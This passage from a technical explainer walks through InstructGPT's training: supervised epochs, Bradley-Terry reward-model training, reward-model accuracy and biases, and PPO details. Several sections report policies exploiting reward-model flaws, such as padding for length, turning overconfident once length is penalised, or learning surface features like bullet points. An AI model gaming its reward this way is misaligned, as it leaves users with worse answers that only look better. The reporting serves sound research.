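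Part of that gain came from the models learning to end their answers. After one epoch they finished 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. InstructGPT's short demonstrations probably made this easier to learn, so repetition may have less benefit there. Gains leveled off once a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training at that point. The smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% by 128 epochs.

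The best number of epochs also depends on how broadly the model will be used. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1B-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1 to 32 epochs. The model improved at mathematics until about the eighth epoch, but its performance on other kinds of reasoning began to decline after two to four epochs.

### How the starting model affects reinforcement learning

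OpenAI tested several starting models by running PPO from each and having people rate the results. The researchers trained the supervised models for one or two epochs and mixed in 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text, separate from the pretraining text they added during PPO. Only the 10% setting stood out. They chose it, with two epochs, but concluded that the results did not seem sensitive to these choices. All the variants were trained for far fewer epochs than the baseline's 16, so the test doesn't show whether a heavily trained model would have been a worse starting point.

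Several later studies indicate that it can be. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using over a million hours of processor time. Models given eight epochs of supervised training scored higher than those given two, but lower after reinforcement learning. For a Qwen3 model, supervised training raised scores before reinforcement learning but lowered them afterward.

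Kang and colleagues then looked for a way to pick good starting models without running reinforcement learning on all of them. Among models trained on the same dataset, ranking by accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.78 with their order after reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.94 for validation loss and 0.92 to 0.95 for the share of problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. So validation loss may have been the right measure for choosing OpenAI's starting models, which is how its researchers used it, even though it was misleading for the baseline.

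The likely reason is that reinforcement learning works by favoring the better responses among those the model writes. A model that has memorized its demonstrations tends to write much the same response every time, which leaves little to choose between. Qi and colleagues, who used PPO as OpenAI did, also found that reinforcement learning added less to overtrained models. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a study of models that navigate through screens, the model given one epoch of supervised training began reinforcement learning with lower rewards than those given up to five, but finished with the highest.

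Some evidence favors longer supervised training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), results after reinforcement learning improved sharply as supervised training continued, peaked at around 3,000 steps, and held up well beyond that. The model had to learn basic skills before reinforcement learning could combine them, so stopping early would have left it without the skills it needed. Most of these experiments also rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas InstructGPT's reward model scored every response. The policy could therefore learn from small differences even when no response was fully right, which may make the starting model less important.

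In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the supervised loss. They attribute the problem to demonstrations that continue in ways the model rarely would, since it will seldom return to such text during reinforcement learning. One version of their method weights each token based on the rest of the demonstration. The weight is high if the model assigns that continuation about the same probability as the demonstration's source did, and low if it assigns a much lower one. On logic puzzles, this raised a small Qwen3 model's success rate after reinforcement learning from 13% to 38%. The calculation requires the probability that the source assigned to each token, which is available when another model wrote the demonstrations. For demonstrations written by people, like OpenAI's, a substitute model would have to estimate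 it.

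## Phase two: training the reward model

Phase three requires a numerical score for every response, but the labelers' rankings show only which responses they preferred, not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts any two scores into the probability that a person would choose one item over the other. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices.

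### How two scores predict a choice

Suppose response A has a score of a and response B a score of b. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength, exp(a) or exp(b), where exp(a) means e to the power a. A's chance of winning is its share of the total strength:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) leaves only the difference between the scores:

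P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a − b))] = σ(a − b),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The odds that A wins are exp(a − b) to 1, so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. With no gap, each response has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The loss for one comparison is the negative log probability of the labeler's choice:

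loss = −log σ(w − l),

where w is the score of the response the labeler chose and l is the score of the other. Phase one used the same principle, but there the model had to predict one token out of a whole vocabulary, and here it predicts one of two outcomes.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so comparisons can't determine the scores themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a statistical survey of RLHF. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Labelers also never compared responses to different prompts, so a poem with a score of 2 is not necessarily better than a recipe with a score of 1.

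The gap between two responses' rewards also mixes how many labelers prefer a response with how strongly they prefer it. If 73% of labelers would choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is 1, whether the rest mildly prefer B or find A offensive. A gap near zero can mean that everyone finds the responses equally good or that people are sharply divided, and the policy receives the same reward in both cases.

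### One output instead of a vocabulary

As GPT-3 reads a text, it produces a vector (a long list of numbers) at each token. Its last layer normally converts this vector into a score for every possible next token. For the reward model, OpenAI replaced that layer with one that multiplies each entry in the vector by a weight and adds up the results to get a single number. In the largest GPT-3 the vector has 12,288 entries, so the new layer is a tiny part of the model.

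Developers commonly use the vector from the end of the response, because by then the model has processed the whole text. In practice, training changes the rest of the model as well as the new layer, so the vectors come to contain more of the information that predicts labelers' choices. Training only the new layer would amount to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' vectors.

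### Keeping each ranking together

A ranking of nine responses produces 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass. Each response could be used in eight separate updates, which is much like training on it for eight epochs.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single item in a batch. The loss for a prompt with K responses is the average over its comparisons:

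loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(w − l).

This version no longer overfit in one pass, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better. It also saved computation, because the reward model runs once for each of the nine responses and the 36 gaps are then calculated by subtraction. Processing the comparisons separately would require 72 runs, two for each pair.

Averaging gives each prompt the same weight, however many responses the labeler ranked. A comparison from a ranking of four therefore counts six times as much as one from a ranking of nine.

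Suppose a labeler ranks four responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D. The reward model gives them scores of 1.2, 0.1, 0.7 and −0.5, which puts B and C in the wrong order.

| Comparison | Gap | Predicted probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| A over D | 1.7 | 85% | 0.17 |
| B over C | −0.6 | 35% | 1.04 |
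| B over D | 0.6 | 65% | 0.44 |
| C over D | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| Average | | | 0.44 |

A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69. The misordered pair, B and C, contributes 1.04, nearly 40% of the total. It also has the most influence on the update, because each comparison pushes its two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.65 for B and C but 0.15 for A and D. Over all six comparisons, the update raises the scores of A and B and lowers those of C and D.

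Swapping the scores of B and C would reduce the average loss to 0.34, and widening the gaps between scores could reduce it further. OpenAI usually had only one ranking per prompt, so the data for that prompt didn't show that another labeler might have chosen a different order. A model that trains on the same rankings repeatedly can therefore become far too confident about them, which is probably why the number of epochs mattered so much.

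### Settings

| Setting | OpenAI's choice | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6B | 175B models could reach a lower validation loss but were less stable |
| Epochs | 1 | More epochs quickly caused overfitting |
| Peak learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶, falling to 10% of that along a cosine curve | Changes of up to 50% made little difference |
| Batch size | 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons | No test reported |
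| Ties | Left out | No test reported |

At 64 prompts per batch, the whole training run took only about 520 updates.

Unlike in phase one, OpenAI treated a rising validation loss as a reason to stop training the reward model. Phase three uses the reward model's scores directly, so overly wide gaps between scores change how strongly the policy is rewarded.

Training for a single epoch became standard practice, but it isn't always best. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models from many combinations of starting model and data. Eight of the 18 best had been trained for two epochs. Training a reward model for more than one epoch did not in itself worsen the policies trained with it.

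A 175B reward model would have taken more compute to run, and its instability would have made it a poor starting point for the value function in phase three, which begins as a copy of the reward model. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

Leaving out ties was simple because the Bradley-Terry loss has no outcome for "equally good". But it discarded some of the labelers' judgments, since OpenAI's interface encouraged them to mark similar responses as tied. As a result, the reward model got no direct training signal that two different responses could deserve the same score.

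After training, OpenAI shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. The shift doesn't change the differences between scores, but it makes them easier to read, since a positive score means the response scored higher than the average demonstration. Scaling the scores would have mattered more, because doubling every score has the same effect in phase three as halving beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

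### How accurate the reward model was

In OpenAI's five-way test, the reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so the reward models were about as good at predicting a labeler's choice as another labeler was.

If every comparison has a right answer and each labeler independently finds it about 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect reward model would match the labelers' choices about 84% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that matches them 72.4% of the time is right about 83% of the time. The same calculation using the left-out labelers' choices gives 79%. Real disagreements about taste make these estimates less reliable, but they show that noisy labels can hide much of a reward model's accuracy.

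Improving the reward model's accuracy is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models for summarization, with 160 million to 13 billion weights, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If doubling the data had the same effect for InstructGPT, doubling the rankings in the middle cost estimate above would cost another $111,000 and raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

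Later results on scaling are more mixed. *WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models of 1.5B to 72B parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size increased, and the larger models improved on questions with well-defined answers. Neither more data nor larger models consistently improved results on tests of subjective preferences, which matter for the open-ended writing, brainstorming and other tasks that InstructGPT's customers mostly requested.

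Size alone is also a poor guide when comparing reward models from different projects. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that the 7B or 8B reward models in two well-known families scored higher than the 20B or 27B versions. Its own models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response, did improve steadily between 7B and 32B. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models under similar conditions, the larger ones also did better.

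A reward model's accuracy varies widely with the kind of comparison. When people made small edits to improve a summary, Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of human judges who preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But on pairs of summaries from policies already trained with human feedback, their reward models agreed with labelers only 62% of the time. Those pairs most resemble what a reward model has to judge late in phase three.

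### Length and other biases

Stiennon and colleagues also found that their reward model favored longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these to human-written ones by about five percentage points.

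A longer response often contains more useful information, so labelers have good reason to choose it. The reward model can learn to associate length itself with quality and give high scores to padding.

Developers have since tried to remove this bias toward long answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a short correct one and a long correct one. The short answers averaged 171 words and the long ones 477. An older reward model chose the long correct answer much more often than the short correct one. Several newer models did the opposite, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

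All five models also gave higher scores to confident wording. They tended to score a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. InstructGPT, by contrast, tends to hedge too much.

Fein and colleagues found a simple way to reduce some of these biases. They took the average of the reward model's final vectors for long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and used the difference as a "length direction". They then removed the component along this direction from each response's vector before the last layer computed the score, which reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy. The same method reduced biases related to an answer's position and to expressions of uncertainty. It was much less effective against preferences for answers that agree with the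 user or share the writing style of particular language models. These preferences don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3B Llama model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The responses became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Once the policy could no longer gain reward by writing more, it gained some by sounding more certain.

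They also proved that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether a correction fixed the problem or shifted it elsewhere, even if the test includes each response's true quality. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model and then measuring several traits of the new responses, such as length, confidence and flattery.

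### Current benchmarks

OpenAI tested its reward model on its own labelers' comparisons. Developers can now compare reward models on public benchmarks. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 72.4%, which measured how often the reward model picked the preferred response from a pair.

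The benchmark covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. It also tests ties, which OpenAI left out of its training. For example, if a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" similarly and any wrong answer lower.

| Model | Average score | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 |
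| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 |

These results are from 2025. Gemini and Claude are general language models that the researchers asked to judge responses, while the Skywork model gives a single score, as InstructGPT's reward model did. The Skywork model has only 8 billion weights, but Fein and colleagues still described it as the leader in 2026. They also found biases in it and four other models, and Lamparth and colleagues used it in their length experiment. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that a reward model is safe to optimize against.

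Strong and weak models score closer together on other benchmarks. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits RewardBench 2 into pairs, which makes it easier. On this version, GPT-5 scored 93.4% and a 4B-parameter Qwen model scored 85.3%. On PPE-Preference, a set of ordinary human preferences, the same two models scored 66.6% and 60.4%. Scores there are probably low partly because people disagree about which response is better, as OpenAI's labelers did.

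### Whether accuracy leads to a better policy

OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggested that a more accurate reward model might not produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues later tested this by using reward models in two ways. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without changing the language model's weights. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses, their RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tasks.

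RewardBench 2 tested 17 reward models by using them to train policies with PPO. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark gave similarly good ones. The results became much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, or if their training prompts were too different. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. OpenAI's choices fit this finding well, since its reward model and policies all came from GPT-3 and most of their prompts came from the same customers.

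Accuracy is not enough, partly because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write. Even if the reward model ranks them all correctly, the policy has little to gain by choosing one over another. The researchers measured the spread of the scores with the reward variance.

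They tested the idea on a 2.8B policy. To avoid paying for human judgments, they used another reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and an existing dataset, and made a sixth that ranked everything correctly but kept the scores close together. They put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of the six models.

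| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained with the perfect ranking improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate models. Across all six, true improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The second figure is negative partly because the researchers designed the perfect model to have low variance. They found that accuracy still matters. A policy trained for longer against an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse, a problem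 called overoptimization. Variance and accuracy together predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The model in the first row was the most accurate of the five ordinary models on the responses that the policy wrote, but a benchmark of existing responses would have ranked it last. This supports OpenAI's decision to have labelers rank responses from its own supervised models, because those responses resembled what the policies would write at the start of phase three. There is less support for using one reward model for all three policy sizes, because Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another.

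Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some have little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score for a response usually does no harm if it is below the policy's average score, because training makes that response less likely anyway. Mistakes about responses that the policy almost never writes also matter little.

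Some errors in the reward can help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. Given the true rewards, it first learned to write the mediocre response almost every time and took a long time to switch to the best one. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy learned to write the best one without this delay.

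Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They tried a modified measure of accuracy that ignored mistakes on low-scoring responses. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but all the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative. As in the study by Razin and colleagues, another reward model was used in place of human judgment, so the results may differ with human judges.

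A reward model can also make the right choice for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two responses, which makes their reasons easier to examine. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost identical scores on three benchmarks. The researchers trained a copy of the same 8B policy with each. The reward rose for both copies, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved.

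Their explanations differed more. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example, a reward model picked the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because it used bullet points. A policy trained on that judgment might learn to use more bullet points instead of being kinder.

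Across the models Lai and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When they counted a choice as correct only if its explanation was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. They tested only a few models, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the explanations. InstructGPT's reward model gave no explanations, so OpenAI could not have used this test.

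Newer benchmarks are designed to predict training results more directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. But no fixed set of responses can show how a reward model will behave with every policy. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend following the recipe behind the highest-scoring reward model, but starting from a model in the same family as the policy, rather than simply downloading the highest-scoring one.

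## Phase three: reinforcement learning with PPO

In phase three, OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

### One iteration

InstructGPT's training program repeated these steps 500 times:

1. Draw 512 prompts at random from the 31,144 customer prompts.
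2. Sample a response to each prompt from the policy at temperature 1, which means drawing tokens with exactly the probabilities the policy gives them. The limit was about 1,000 tokens.
3. Run the reward model on each prompt and response to get a score.
4. Run the reference model on the same responses, and subtract its log probability for each token from the policy's. The result is the token's log-ratio.
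5. Combine the log-ratios and the score into a reward for each token.
6. Run the value function on the responses, and estimate how much better or worse than expected each token turned out.
7. Split the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64.
8. Update the policy and the value function once on each minibatch, then throw the responses away.

The weights change only in the last step of each iteration, so all eight updates use rewards and estimates from the policy as it was at the start. Each prompt came up about eight times over the run, but the policy wrote a new response each time.

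### A reward for every token

The reward model gives one score for the whole response, and the program adds that score to the reward for the last token. Every token also gets its own share of the KL penalty:

rₜ = −β · log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)], plus the reward-model score if yₜ is the last token.

Here yₜ is the token, sₜ is the prompt and all the tokens before yₜ, π is the policy's probability, and π_ref is the reference model's. The return at a token is the sum of its reward and all later rewards.

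Suppose a response has four tokens with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, and the reward model gives it a score of 1.5. With beta at 0.02, OpenAI's setting, the rewards and returns are:

| Token | Log-ratio | KL part of the reward | Reward-model score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.010 | | −0.010 | 1.468 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.004 | | 0.004 | 1.478 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.020 | | −0.020 | 1.474 |
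| 4 | 0.3 | −0.006 | 1.5 | 1.494 | 1.494 |

The second token receives a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The return at the first token, 1.468, is the score minus beta times the sum of the log-ratios, which is the reward for the whole response including the KL penalty.

The returns are almost identical, so they contain very little information about which tokens made the response good. For example, the last column doesn't show whether the third token turned a vague answer into a correct one.

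### Why the task is called a bandit

Ouyang and colleagues describe phase three as a bandit environment. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where one pull of the lever has no effect on the next. A whole response counts as a single action, like one pull.

PPO nevertheless treats each token as an action, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries. This is consistent with the bandit view, which treats the whole response as one action, because log probabilities add up across tokens, so the KL penalty can be split among them without changing the total reward. The policy also doesn't have to learn how its actions change the situation, since writing a token simply adds it to the text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as the main appeal of the bandit view, which allows simpler training methods.

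*Back to Basics* (2024) argues for one such method, which treats the whole response as one action because the score arrives only at the end. The method subtracts a baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far, from the reward and raises or lowers the probability of the whole response according to the difference. If the baseline were 1.0, all four tokens in the example would get the same push of 0.468. PPO is meant to improve on this by estimating each token's contribution.

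Most reinforcement learning applies a discount, which makes later rewards count for less, but OpenAI did not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would receive credit for less than 1% of the score. Lambert points out that discounting makes little sense when the score is for the whole response.

### Advantages and the value function

The advantage of a token measures how much better it is than what the policy would write on average at that point:

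A(sₜ, yₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ).

V(sₜ) is the average return when the policy generates the rest of the response from sₜ. Q(sₜ, yₜ) is the average return when the next token is yₜ and the policy generates the rest. In the earlier example, a model gave Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each as the capital of Australia. If responses that continue with Canberra have an average return of 1.6 and those that continue with Sydney have an average return of 0.4, then V is 1.0, and the advantages are +0.6 for Canberra and −0.6 for Sydney.

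The basic update, called the policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction

g = average of Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ),

where ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise the token's log probability fastest. Tokens with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so. If the update used returns instead of advantages, it would push up both Canberra and Sydney. The policy would still improve on average, because Canberra gets the harder push, but it would need many more samples for the difference to stand out from the noise.

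The value function estimates V at each token. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a target based on the rewards that followed.

OpenAI made the value function a separate 6B model. Stiennon and colleagues had found that if the policy and value function shared weights, updates to the value function could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. Separate weights prevented this, but used more memory than a single network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the value. InstructGPT's 1.3B and 175B policies needed a separate model anyway, because they were not the same size as the value function.

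The value function started as a copy of the reward model, which could already score complete responses. It then had to learn to predict that score from an unfinished response, which is a substantial change. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the 2020 summarization work, found that its reward models' outputs were almost always negative at every token except the last, because reward-model training had used only the output at the last token. A value function copied from such a model therefore starts with poor predictions for most of the response.

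### Generalized advantage estimation

The program has one sampled response to each prompt and an imperfect value function, and it must estimate advantages from these. It begins with the change in expected reward at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is zero after the last token. If the value function were exactly right, δₜ would on average equal the advantage. Since it isn't, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding the later changes too, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step. Without a discount, the estimate is

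Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … .

With λ at 0, the estimate relies entirely on the value function's next prediction, so it has low variance but is biased if the value function is wrong. With λ at 1, the predictions in between cancel out, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ). This removes that bias, but everything that happens later in the response adds noise. Schulman and Moritz's team considered bias the more serious problem, because more samples reduce noise but can't correct a systematic error.

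Suppose the value function predicts 0.9, 1.0, 0.7 and 1.3 before the four tokens in the example.

| Token | Predicted value | Return | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.468 | 0.090 | 0.499 | 0.568 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.478 | −0.296 | 0.430 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.474 | 0.580 | 0.764 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.494 | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

The second token lowered the predicted value from 1.0 to 0.7, so with λ at 0 the update would make that token less probable. With λ at 0.95 the token also gets credit for the good ending, and the update makes it more probable. Which update is right depends on whether the second token helped produce that ending or the third token made up for a bad second token.

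Stiennon and colleagues used a λ of 0.95. OpenAI did not publish the value for InstructGPT, and 0.95 would have had a different effect there because responses could be much longer. The final reward's weight in the first token's estimate is λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. That weight is 9% in a 48-token summary but 0.6% in a 100-token response, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the value function's predictions.

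### Clipping

The advantages describe the policy that wrote the responses, but each update changes the policy. If training continues on the same responses for too long, the estimates stop being valid. PPO tracks this with the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ).

It then maximizes the average over tokens of

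min[ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ],

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. OpenAI set ε to 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

The third token in the example has an advantage of 0.764. If its probability was 0.20 when the policy wrote it, the objective behaves as follows:

| Current probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect on the update |
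|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.764 | Raises the probability |
| 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.993 | 0.917 | 0.917 | None |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.535 | 0.611 | 0.535 | Raises the probability |

At a probability of 0.26, the smaller term is a constant, 1.2 × 0.764, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective. At 0.14, the token has become less probable despite its positive advantage, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other tokens. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the update can raise the probability again. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability further does not improve the objective once the ratio falls below 0.8.

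Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Without a limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty in place of clipping averaged 0.74.

Those experiments made several passes over each batch, and Stiennon and colleagues made four, but InstructGPT's training made only one. In the first of the eight minibatches, the policy is the same one that generated the responses, so every ratio is exactly 1 and PPO's update is the ordinary policy gradient. By the eighth, the policy has been updated seven times, all on other responses. Clipping should therefore rarely have had any effect, except perhaps on improbable tokens, whose ratios can change quickly. This is an inference from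 the settings, because OpenAI published no figures on how often ratios left the clipping range.

Clipping also doesn't strictly limit the ratio. It removes a token's own contribution to the gradient once the ratio is out of range, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can move the ratio further. Some of OpenAI's runs diverged even with clipping.

Clipping keeps each update close to the policy at the start of the iteration, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model throughout training. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that these two constraints increasingly conflict during training, because fewer and fewer policies satisfy both. They added two KL penalties to the advantage estimates, one for distance from the iteration's starting policy and one for distance from the reference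 model. A language model acting as judge preferred ordinary PPO's responses to those of the model before PPO training 81% of the time. With two penalties, the figure was 88% without clipping and 90% with it, so clipping added little once something else limited the size of the updates. If clipping rarely took effect in InstructGPT, the conflict was probably mild there.

### OpenAI's settings

InstructGPT's third phase was much shorter than that of the summarization project, and its settings differed in several other ways.

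| Setting | InstructGPT | Summarization (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Episodes per batch | 512 | 512 for 1.3B; 256 for 6.7B |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |
| Policy learning rate | Constant after warmup; final values unpublished | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for 1.3B and 7 × 10⁻⁶ for 6.7B, falling in a straight line |
| Value function learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the 1.3B and 6B policies; 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 175B | Not given separately |
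| Beta | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| λ | Unpublished | 0.95 |
| Discount | None | None |

InstructGPT trained for 500 iterations of eight minibatches each, or 4,000 updates. The summarization policies trained on about 16 times as many responses as InstructGPT, counting repeats. OpenAI trained a 1.3B InstructGPT model for more than 256,000 episodes and found no benefit from the extra training.

Over the first 10 iterations, the policy's learning rate rose from a tenth of its peak to the full value. Warmup is common in this kind of training, and here it probably also let the value function improve before full-sized policy updates relied on its predictions.

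OpenAI also kept a running average of the weights to smooth out the noise of individual updates. At each step, the new average was 0.992 times the old one plus 0.008 times the current weights, which is roughly an average over the last 125 steps. OpenAI did not specify whether a step was one minibatch or one iteration. The average covered about 16 iterations if a step was a minibatch, or about a quarter of the run if it was an iteration.

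### What OpenAI searched for and what it left out

For the 1.3B and 6B policies, Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. Without pretraining text in the updates, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, diverged. Runs with pretraining text were less sensitive to the learning rate. At 175B, the researchers had the resources to test only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶. They chose the final models by the labelers' average ratings on the scale from 1 to 7.

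OpenAI tuned the batch size only on the 1.3B model, testing 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 episodes. Human ratings were best at 512. It then fixed the batch at that size and tried minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64. A minibatch of 32 did slightly better than 64, but OpenAI used 64 because it made fuller use of the processors. Most of the 175B policy's settings therefore came from a model less than a hundredth of its size.

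Anyone repeating phase three has to choose several settings that OpenAI did not report. Besides λ and the final policy learning rates, these include whether to rescale the advantages, how to weight or limit the value function's updates, and what reward to give responses that reach the length limit without ending. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* contains plausible choices from the summarization work. The summarization program subtracted the mean from the advantages in each minibatch and divided by their standard deviation, so only differences between tokens mattered. It also clipped changes in the value function at 0.2 and gave unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, since a reward model trained only at the end of complete responses gives no meaningful score for unfinished ones.

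The published account leaves out enough detail that two faithful reproductions could behave differently. For example, it is consistent with policy learning rates of both 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the second makes updates about three times as large.

### When a value function helps

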